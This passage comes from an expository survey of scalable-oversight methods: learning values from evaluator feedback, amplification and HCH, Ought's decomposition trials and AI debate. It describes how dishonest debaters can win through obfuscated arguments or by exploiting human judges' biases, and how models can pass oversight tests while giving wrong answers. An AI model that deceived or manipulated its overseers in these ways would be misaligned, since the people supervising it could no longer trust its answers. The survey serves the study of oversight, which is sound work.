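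Developers can also remove ambiguity by assuming something about the values. In another example from Lang and Forré, a child rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four ratings are enough to work out all four values, but if none of the rated stories is scary, the child's view of scariness remains unknown. Lang and Forré then assume that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons. The other ratings put moral lessons at −1, so scariness must be +1. But a child who hated both would have given the same ratings, and would be given scary stories.

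A mistaken belief model can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the developer wrongly assumes that the evaluator thought the hole in C was twice as serious as it was. The same three scores now imply that a hole is worth −2.5, and this wrong model fits them as exactly as the right one does. The developer therefore cannot use the scores to choose between the belief models, just as the labels could not be used to distinguish "correct" from "approved by the overseer". A model of the overseer's errors acts as a prior over correct judgments, and a good fit to the labels does not show that the prior was right.

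### Reading an evaluator's beliefs from a neural network

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement that the developer know the evaluator's true belief model. They say one belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the other can. If a model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, any values that fit the feedback in that model give the right answer. A model that covers more possibilities may also leave more ambiguity, so the developer can't just choose one that allows everything.

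They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one, but cares only about whether the hand presses the button, not which way round the scene is. A developer could use a model that gives every position its own value, except that mirror-image positions share one. This model covers the evaluator's own and leaves no ambiguity. Without that condition, adding 1 to the value of a press in one position and subtracting 1 in its mirror image would not change the evaluator's feedback.

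For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The network reads a full record of what the AI system did, and the developer treats the network's internal activity as the true features. An adapted copy reads only what the evaluator saw, and its activity stands for the evaluator's beliefs. The developer finds the weights that best predict the evaluator's feedback from the copy's activity, then applies the same weights to the original network's activity. Nobody has to name the features, as long as some linear formula could translate the network's activity into the evaluator's concepts and beliefs. Research that extracts recognisable concepts from language models in this way gives the idea some support.

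The adapted copy is the most speculative part. If the evaluator is only missing information, as with a bad camera angle, the developer can give the same network the same limited view. If the evaluator sees everything but does not understand it, the copy has to miss the same things. One suggestion is to tell the network to think like a typical human evaluator. However, networks can output a false statement while their internal activity still reflects the truth, so the copy might imitate the evaluator's answer and still represent the hole. Another suggestion is to use an earlier, less capable version of the network. It would miss some flaws, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be the ones that a tired engineer misses.

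Even if the copy worked, the evaluator would have to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. This seems realistic for the contract of several thousand pages, since lawyers can spot most kinds of bad clause in a short contract. It is less realistic for mistakes like the aether, which the whole panel of physicists would have shared.

### Evidence that beliefs change the labels

Lang and Forré ran no experiments, but others have tested whether an evaluator's beliefs affect their labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs about how capable the AI system is. In their main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. Suppose arriving quickly is worth 1, going over the cliff −1 and taking the safe road 0. An evaluator who thinks the car has an 80% chance of staying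 on the cliff road values that road at 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained car would really stay on the road only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2, and training on the evaluator's label teaches the car to take the worse route.

Dandekar and colleagues used a simple intervention to change human participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, which significantly changed the behaviour participants preferred. In simulations, they found that evaluators often do worse when they assume the agent will act perfectly, and that training usually goes best when evaluators have accurate beliefs about what it can do. This supports the claim that labels depend on beliefs as well as values. It also suggests that developers could correct people's beliefs before they give labels, which is simpler than modelling those beliefs. Developers can do this when they know the truth about the car, but they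 can't tell an evaluator whether the flood plan will succeed.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) is a theoretical study of AI systems that cannot see everything relevant to a person's feedback, such as the person's goals and interpretations. A reward model with exact beliefs about these hidden facts can distinguish cases that otherwise look identical. Whether this makes the learned rewards more accurate depends on how good the estimated beliefs are and what preference data is available.

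### Choices made with and without time to think

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, suggested that comparing the choices a person makes with and without time to deliberate also helps to separate their values from their mistakes. Kosoy treats irrationality as the result of limited computing power and odd starting beliefs, including beliefs about questions that pure reasoning could settle.

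In Kosoy's example, an agent starts out 90% sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, and then sees the result of a controlled trial. If it has no time to think, it does not connect the trial to the question and takes the homeopathic pill, but given time it works out that the trial indicates which treatment works better.

| Trial favours | No time to think | Time to think |
|---|---|---|
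| Conventional medicine | Homeopathic pill | Conventional pill |
| Homeopathy | Homeopathic pill | Homeopathic pill |

The hasty choices alone would fit an agent that likes homeopathic pills for their own sake. The agent's choice of the conventional pill in the top row suggests that it wants whichever medicine works. An AI system that inferred this could recommend the conventional pill even to an agent with no time to think, who would always choose the homeopathic one.

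Kosoy hoped that this method would recover what people would choose after long deliberation without anyone having to specify how they should deliberate, including how many copies of a person should think and for how many years. But the method assumes that thinking improves choices. The table would look the same if the agent truly valued homeopathic pills and tended to talk itself out of its values when it thought for too long. An altruist might believe that the novel similarly leads its readers away from their true values when it turns them into egoists.

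Kosoy argued in defence that people already distinguish their mistakes from their values. Someone who notices a bias in their own behaviour usually concludes that they did something stupid, not that they don't know what they want. Kosoy also imagined thousands of brilliant people studying a cooperative alien species for generations, and argued that they would probably come to understand the aliens' values, and that a machine should be able to do the same. This is a reason to think that workable assumptions exist, but it does not specify them. Kosoy accepted that searching for values and starting beliefs at the same time might overfit, and hoped that the right formal theory would strike a good balance.

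In another example, about philosophical questions, the aliens hold red cubes sacred but disagree about blue ones. Kosoy supposes that, with enough time, they would conclude that blue cubes are sacred too, so an AI system should treat them as sacred now. On this view, the aliens are uncertain about what follows from rules they already use. Kripke's sceptic would deny that their past use of the rules determines the answer.

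A researcher who debated this with Kosoy doubted that people have a fixed set of values hidden behind their mistakes. A person may contain several processes with different goals, or have preferences that develop differently depending on what they think about first. The researcher's example was a committee that has not yet found a good compromise. Its past decisions do not contain the compromise, so the only way to infer it may be to work out how the members would deliberate and what they would eventually agree on.

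Another participant pointed out that developers could not tell if a method for extracting values had gone wrong, since they have no independent record of a person's true values. This participant therefore preferred to build on short-term predictions of human behaviour, because people can test them and so the prior can be somewhat inaccurate.

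## Amplification: many short deliberations in place of one long one

Amplification builds up judgments that might take one person centuries, using predictions that people can test. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed the idea. A person gets a few minutes with a hard question and may pass parts of it to AI assistants trained to predict what a person would answer. Christiano and colleagues present this as an alternative to inferring people's values from their behaviour, which would need a model of human error that data cannot confirm.

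### How each assistant helps to train the next

Suppose a city wants to know which of two public transport designs is better. Developers could train an AI system to imitate human verdicts, but those may be far from the best possible, and evidence of how a transport system works in the long run takes ten years to arrive. Amplification builds an answer in rounds.

In the first round the assistants can't help yet, so the person answers alone, in perhaps 15 minutes. The person answers many other questions in the same way, and developers train a model to predict the answers. In the second round, the person asks copies of that model sub-questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The person then combines the replies into an answer, which should be a little better than the person or the model would have given alone. Developers train the model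 on these combined answers. In the third round, the copy that gets the question about cost can therefore answer it about as well as a person with assistants. The cycle then repeats.

If $H$ is the person and $X_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, each round aims for

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

where the right-hand side is the person working with copies of $X_n$. Distillation is the step that trains a single fast model to give the slow team's answers. In practice, Christiano and colleagues run these steps continuously. They also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, so that the person does not have to produce every label.

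In amplification, the only standard for the answers is how the person splits the question and combines the replies. This includes value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction is acceptable for the sake of shorter journeys. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go through a similar loop, but it had an external standard, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. One amounts to following a parcel among 64 people, each of whom has one fixed person they hand it to. To find who holds the parcel after 40 passes, the decomposer asks who holds it after 20, then who holds it 20 passes later. The model first learned to answer questions about two or three passes, and those answers helped it learn about longer chains.

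On all five puzzles, the model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the true answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of true answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer about 40 passes depends on correct answers about 20 passes. A short program, not a person, split the questions, so the experiment shows that the loop can be stable, but not whether people could split the transport question.

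### HCH and 500 years of thought

Christiano calls the idealised limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who have help from further copies, and so on without end. If $\text{HCH}_0(Q)$ is the person's unaided answer to question $Q$, then for greater depths

$$\text{HCH}_d(Q) = \text{the person's answer to } Q \text{ when they can consult } \text{HCH}_{d-1}$$

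HCH is whatever these answers settle on as $d$ grows.

The objection to Armstrong's proposal was that nobody can put a human in a box to think for 500 years. At 15 minutes each, 500 years of continuous thought comes to about 17.5 million consultations. If everyone in the tree asks five sub-questions, and the person at the top is at depth 0, the number of consultations down to depth $d$ is

$$N(d) = 1 + 5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^d = \frac{5^{d+1} - 1}{4}$$

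| Depth | Consultations | Total thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 6 | 1½ hours |
| 3 | 156 | 39 hours |
| 5 | 3,906 | 41 days |
| 8 | 488,281 | 14 years |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | 348 years |
| 11 | 61,035,156 | 1,741 years |

The tree's total deliberation time passes 500 years at depth 11. If every prediction were perfect, training would reach that depth in 12 rounds. Each label would take at most 15 minutes of one person's time, because the model's predictions would replace the answers of everyone further down the tree.

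However, 500 years of thought in 15-minute pieces differs from one continuous train of thought. If everyone asks their five questions at once, the longest chain of people who build on each other's work has 12 members, which is three hours of thought. People can make longer chains by waiting for one reply before asking the next question, but they can pass on only what fits in a message that the next person has time to read. Someone who has worked on a problem for thirty years may have a feel for it that they cannot write down, and some deliberation may depend on knowledge of that kind.

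On this approach, the correct judgment is the output of a specified process, HCH. This is more definite than the result of one person's endless reflection, because it depends only on what a rested person would write in 15 minutes, given a question and some replies. Developers can observe any of these consultations and can hire enough people to run a small tree in full.

Somebody still has to pick the person, the time limit and the maximum message length. The answers might also never settle. If the person always gave the opposite of their assistant's answer, $\text{HCH}_d$ would alternate between yes and no forever as $d$ increases. Stopping at depth 11 would prevent this, but 11 is as arbitrary as 500 years. Even when the process gives a definite answer, that answer may be bad.

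### Would the tree give good answers?

Ought's "factored cognition hypothesis" is the hope that people can break any complex task into simpler and simpler pieces. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano added that this might make the work much slower. A related idea, universality, is that people may be capable enough that a large group of them could, given time, work out anything a far cleverer thinker could, just as a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can.

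One argument for universality is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program. In the basic tree, people only ask and answer questions. A variant called strong HCH also lets them message each other directly and share a memory, which removes the limits imposed by the tree's shape. But someone still has to know which program to run. If the people in the tree run a learning program that none of them understands, its output hardly counts as their judgment.

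Christiano and colleagues make a more practical case. Organisations often do much better than individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no careers or rivalries to manage. The copies don't have to work together efficiently, since their answer is still a useful label even if ten of them do only 10% better than one.

Critics doubt that people can split up every kind of learning. Ought hoped to have people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read, with each person working for only a short time. A student would normally spend months absorbing the subject first. In a discussion with Christiano, one critic likewise argued that people have a prior about what humans value, partly inherited and partly learned, and that they revise it through changes in the brain that they cannot describe. The tree can use this knowledge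 only as far as its members already have it or can put it into words.

Christiano replied that an AI system could admit ignorance on such questions or leave them to another process. He would be satisfied if it could discuss the risk sensibly with people and act reasonably given its limits. This is a modest and sensible aim for an assistant, but it weakens HCH as a definition of the correct judgment, because HCH might return a question about how many people should exist, unanswered, to the people who asked it.

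Errors may also build up, as in any long deliberation. If one consultation in a thousand goes wrong at random, a tree of depth 5 has only a 2% chance of containing no errors. A single error doesn't necessarily spoil the final answer, because people higher up can check what they receive, which helps when an answer is easier to check than to find. In one of the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, the task is to find the shortest route between two points. The program that splits the question checks whether the proposed first stop is next to the starting point, and rejects the answer if it isn't.

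They help less against answers that exploit human weaknesses. Suppose someone asks for the most convincing case for a sea wall, and the people below them in the tree compare a million drafts. If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a false argument that almost everyone finds irresistible, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and that draft is likely to win even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

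Christiano accepted that a large organisation of well-meaning people can work against what those people want, but he hoped that careful sub-questions would prevent this. For example, "What is the fastest way to make toast?" can lead to a search that considers only speed, so it is better to also ask for each method's pros and cons. He also said he did not know exactly what people in the tree should do to stay safe.

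### The prior in distillation and in the tree

Amplification replaces one large step from easy cases to hard ones with many small steps. In each round, developers can draw a new question at random, have the person answer it with the current assistants, and compare the result with the new model's prediction. Training and test cases then come from the same pool, so the test is reliable. The pool has to include the questions developers care about and all the sub-questions that people in the tree would ask.

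The model's inductive bias determines what it does on questions that nobody tests. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model does not keep the structure of the tree and may solve a problem in a completely different way. A shortcut that gives a wrong answer to one question in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions, and its errors can then enter the labels for the next round. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long disagreed with Christiano about this approach, doubts that machine learning offers a way to make a model match its labels without giving it unwanted aims.

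The people in the tree also need their own prior whenever they draw conclusions from data. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which nobody can work out by splitting the question into simpler ones, because someone has to go and look. Ordinary machine learning stores vast numbers of such facts in a neural network. To match the network, the people in the tree would somehow have to examine all its training data and draw their own conclusions.

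Suppose the city has ten million tide readings and wants a forecast for 2086. A neural network would extrapolate from the readings according to its inductive bias. In the tree, some people propose explanations, others work out how probable the readings would be under each, and someone judges how plausible each explanation was before seeing the readings. This is Bayes' rule with an explicit prior, which others can inspect and dispute, though it may still be bad.

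Christiano thinks amplification must still use data at least as well as ordinary machine learning does. Splitting questions into parts does not remove the need to learn from evidence. If the tree forecasts floods less accurately than a neural network trained directly on the readings, developers will be tempted to use the network, even if they cannot tell what else it has learned. He wants safe systems to be economically competitive with unsafe ones so that developers do not face this choice.

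In principle, the tree could search through every possible explanation. There are $2^{100}$ explanations that are 100 bits long, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a tree with five branches at each step has enough people at depth 44 to give each explanation to a different person. Nobody could run such a tree, so a distilled model would have to produce the explanation that the search would have selected, without doing the search. Christiano identified another difficulty, that amplification splits a task only into pieces that the finished AI system can also do. A system may be able to state the height of the Eiffel Tower without being able to work out such a fact from the evidence. By 2021 he was therefore more interested in adding a separate search for background text that people take as given when they answer.

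### Ought's trials with people

Ought began by testing whether people could divide up work. Ought (2018) describes two web apps used for this. In Mosaic, people split questions into sub-questions, while in Relay they could organise the work however they liked. One Relay participant, who worked on programming problems in ten-minute turns, sometimes needed a whole turn to read a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The participant made the most progress when there was an obvious next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

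Ought then switched from producing answers in pieces to evaluating experts' work in pieces. In the experiment reported in Ought (2020), an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim, whether it was true or false, with quotations and, in the deeper version, sub-claims. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step of the argument. Other participants each judged how likely one step was to hold, without seeing the rest. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments.

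| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| Claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Claim, sub-claims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought also chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results, and other settings reduced the accuracy of the deepest trees to 59% or 55%. The experiment could not establish whether sub-claims helped.

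One of the mistakes shows that people can lose context when they split a text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations supporting it the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The review as a whole makes clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed this. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing, which is hard to show with a quotation.

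Ought expected deeper trees to do better, and they might. But if success may require a tree far larger than anyone can staff, any affordable trial with people can provide only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### Decomposition with language models

Language models make much larger trials possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time could rarely solve it with more than five or six disks when working through the whole puzzle alone.

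The researchers treated each move as a separate task. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, were given the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The copies voted until one answer was three votes ahead. The system discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted, since these faults often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed all the moves without an error.

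If each vote is right with probability $p$, and the wrong votes all go to the same alternative, the chance that the right answer is first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, a step fails about once in a billion times. At that rate, the tree of 61 million consultations would have a 94% chance of containing no errors, compared with practically no chance without voting. Voting is a strong answer to the worry about accumulating errors, but only if the errors are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The copies of one person that make up HCH would tend to share mistakes, as the physicists did about the aether.

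The puzzle also leaves out much of what makes amplification difficult. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to work out how to split the task, and they describe that as a separate open question. The disk positions fit in a short message, so each copy could pass on everything the next one needed.

Splitting a task brings little benefit if a model can already do the whole of it. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods on *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems. A model got 33.1% right when it answered directly, 93.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 92.7% when it made a plan first and followed it. Planning used about 18% more text. These problems are easy for current models, so the result is weak evidence about tasks too large for a single attempt.

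Developers have also started to give the person's part in amplification to a model. *J-Zero* (2026) uses one prompt to have a language model break a task into three to five simpler ones, ordered so that earlier answers can help with later ones, and another to have it combine the solutions into one answer and fix any contradictions or obvious mistakes. This needs much less human work, but it changes the definition of a correct judgment, because the model now makes the choices that Christiano's scheme left to a person and used to define a good answer.

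*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the expertise instead of the task, so that each expert only rules out answers in their own field. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to say that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they do. The transport question divides fairly naturally into costs, benefits and risks, but it is much less clear how to divide the question of how many people should exist.

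## Debate: a short judgment on a contest between two AI systems

Amplification relies on a person to ask the right sub-questions, while debate gives that job to an AI system rewarded for finding the weakest point in another system's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses. The systems learn by playing many such games, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

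Neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, developers can take a system's opening answer and skip the debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the judge can check, while an honest opponent only has to expose one flaw. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* hypothesizes that debating in the way that most convinces a human produces true and useful answers.

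### One line of argument for a whole tree

In an example from Irving and Askell, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater can't think of a reply, so Bali wins.

The debate could have gone many other ways. The Alaska debater might have said that Bali is too hot, and the Bali debater might have replied that this person prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater might have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the Bali debater that it is January. Either could have brought up the cost, the length of the flight or the jet lag. If every statement had five possible replies, a debate of six statements could take $5^6$, or 15,625, different courses, and the judge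 reads only one of them.

That one course is informative if the debaters can predict which arguments will succeed. A skilled debater for Alaska raises the passport problem because it is the best objection to Bali available, so if it fails, the weaker objections would probably have failed too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end. One game is some evidence of who is the better player. The inference depends on how good the debaters are. If neither of them thought of a travel warning for Bali, the verdict doesn't take it into account.

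### What a judge with little time could settle

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, makes this idea more exact. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a manageable number of steps. NP contains problems whose solutions it can check in a manageable number of steps, such as a very large sudoku. PSPACE contains problems that it can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is working out who wins a board game from a given position if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves is limited.

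Suppose the judge is a fast program $H$ that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it answers questions alone, it can handle problems in P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the pair can handle NP. With an opponent who can reply, the answer to question $q$ is yes when

$$\exists x\; \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there is a statement $x$ for which the judge says yes whatever reply $y$ the opponent makes. Longer debates add statements and replies to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that a suitable fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the length of the debate can grow with the size of the question.

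They illustrate this with prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose a debater claims there are 173. It must also say how many are below 512 and how many are above. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if the debater's two counts add up to 173, at least one must be false. The opponent picks a false one, and the debater has to split that range in the same way. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A hundred splits would cover all the numbers below $2^{100}$, which nobody could check one by one. A debater who gives the true count at the start can defend it at every split.

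The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and its authors offer it only as an analogy for debates with human judges. The judge also needs something to check. For example, a debate can't settle how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

The judge in the first experiment was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. The researchers then had one debater argue for the true digit and another for a false one, revealing pixels in turn. According to *AI safety via debate*, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance.

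### The verdict under best play

In debate, the correct judgment is the verdict a limited judge would give if both sides played as well as possible. This verdict is meant to approximate reflective equilibrium, with the debaters supplying knowledge and pointing out biases. Nobody can observe perfect play on a hard question, so developers can only approximate this verdict, as with HCH.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) separates the definition of a correct judgment from the method used to approximate it, as David Krueger recommended. It describes a hypothetical process, $M$, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has human judges, or models that simulate them, rule on every line. $M$ is far too large to run in practice. A developer would have to show both that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$ and that $M$'s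 answers are mostly true.

For a factual question, we can at least say what it would mean for $M$ to be wrong. But two judges might hear the same perfect debate about how many people should exist and reach opposite verdicts, and the definition doesn't favour either of them. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgments.

A debater can also argue that a question has no clear answer. It could say, for example, that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and its opponent would then have to show that one place has an advantage the other place cannot make up for. The judge has to reward such arguments only when they succeed. If the judge is too lenient, debaters will learn to claim ignorance about everything.

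### Good judges and bad judges

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to change their mind would become more accurate, because an honest debater could point out the bias. But a judge who readily accepts anything that confirms a prejudice would do worse than without a debate, because debaters would win by appealing to that prejudice.

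Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If eleven people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each has a 40% chance. Irving and Askell don't know where the threshold for debate lies or which side of it people are on. The threshold may also differ so much between questions that even very good judges fall below it on some.

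In an informal trial, two experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. The judge's weaknesses also helped the liars in the experiment with digits. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly, but the liars found where it was weak, and their successes were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

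In experiments up to 2024, debate usually helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but it did not consistently help when everyone had the same information. Researchers often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate did better than consultancy in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. An AI system that usually believes its own answers would be a less misleading consultant. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of AI-assisted oversight had seemed to succeed. They found that part of the success probably came from the human evaluators knowing things the AI models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models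 improve.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three short turns each.

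| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the small drop after consultancy is not. The people who read debates started below 50%, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, so a developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to rely on. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

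Language models did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they gave it a false one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These last two changes are small but in the direction the threshold conjecture predicts.

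Persuasive tricks also work on people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used AI to generate 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early claim intended to anchor the judge. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so it had no chance to point the tricks out. A trained opponent might do so, but a trained debater would presumably also find better tricks.

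In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate works. One model proposed and defended a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic and did not require the proposer to defend an answer it would not have given. The table shows the gain on a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

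| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are no different from chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A judge's skill at solving the problems did not predict whether it would benefit. This is only a hypothesis because there were five pairings, but it suggests the threshold may depend as much on how a judge handles the critique as on its ability. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

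### A flaw that neither side can find

Even a perfect judge can fail if the debaters cannot find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on a project in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The team kept finding ways for a dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to stop them. For example, debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them, so the team let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which did not know what had happened since.

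The team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be a mistake, but neither knows where it is.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and supports this in two steps, first that it has no prime factor below some number $X$, and second that it has none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but cannot tell which without finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses which step is false, the dishonest one splits that step's range in two and the problem repeats.

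The honest debater can reply with a proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest debater can raise the same objection, that the proof surely contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error but can't locate it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks one random step per debate, it will take about 1,000 debates on average to find the false step.

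Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rely on hard factoring problems. They were more worried that people could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. A debater starts with a sub-claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true. If the sub-claim is false, the debater can use it to support other falsehoods. After enough such steps, the argument contains a mistake that is very hard to find.

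Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. An expert may know from experience how an iceberg will behave, but have to convince a layperson through dozens of small steps that do not match the expert's own reasoning. If the argument has 60 steps and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

This greatly weakens the result about PSPACE, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to check or so robust that only many mistakes could overturn it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing everything out does not solve the problem, because a computation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person to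 judge.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an honest debater does not have to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller ones. The process repeats until a sub-claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

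If $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability for the last sub-claim, and $v$ is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not, the prover's payoff in that round is

$$a\,(v - \hat p)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the prover said the probability was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work in a similar way, but instead of a person's verdict they use what the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims imply about the larger one. An estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent will therefore lose points.

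Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims and one is false, but neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

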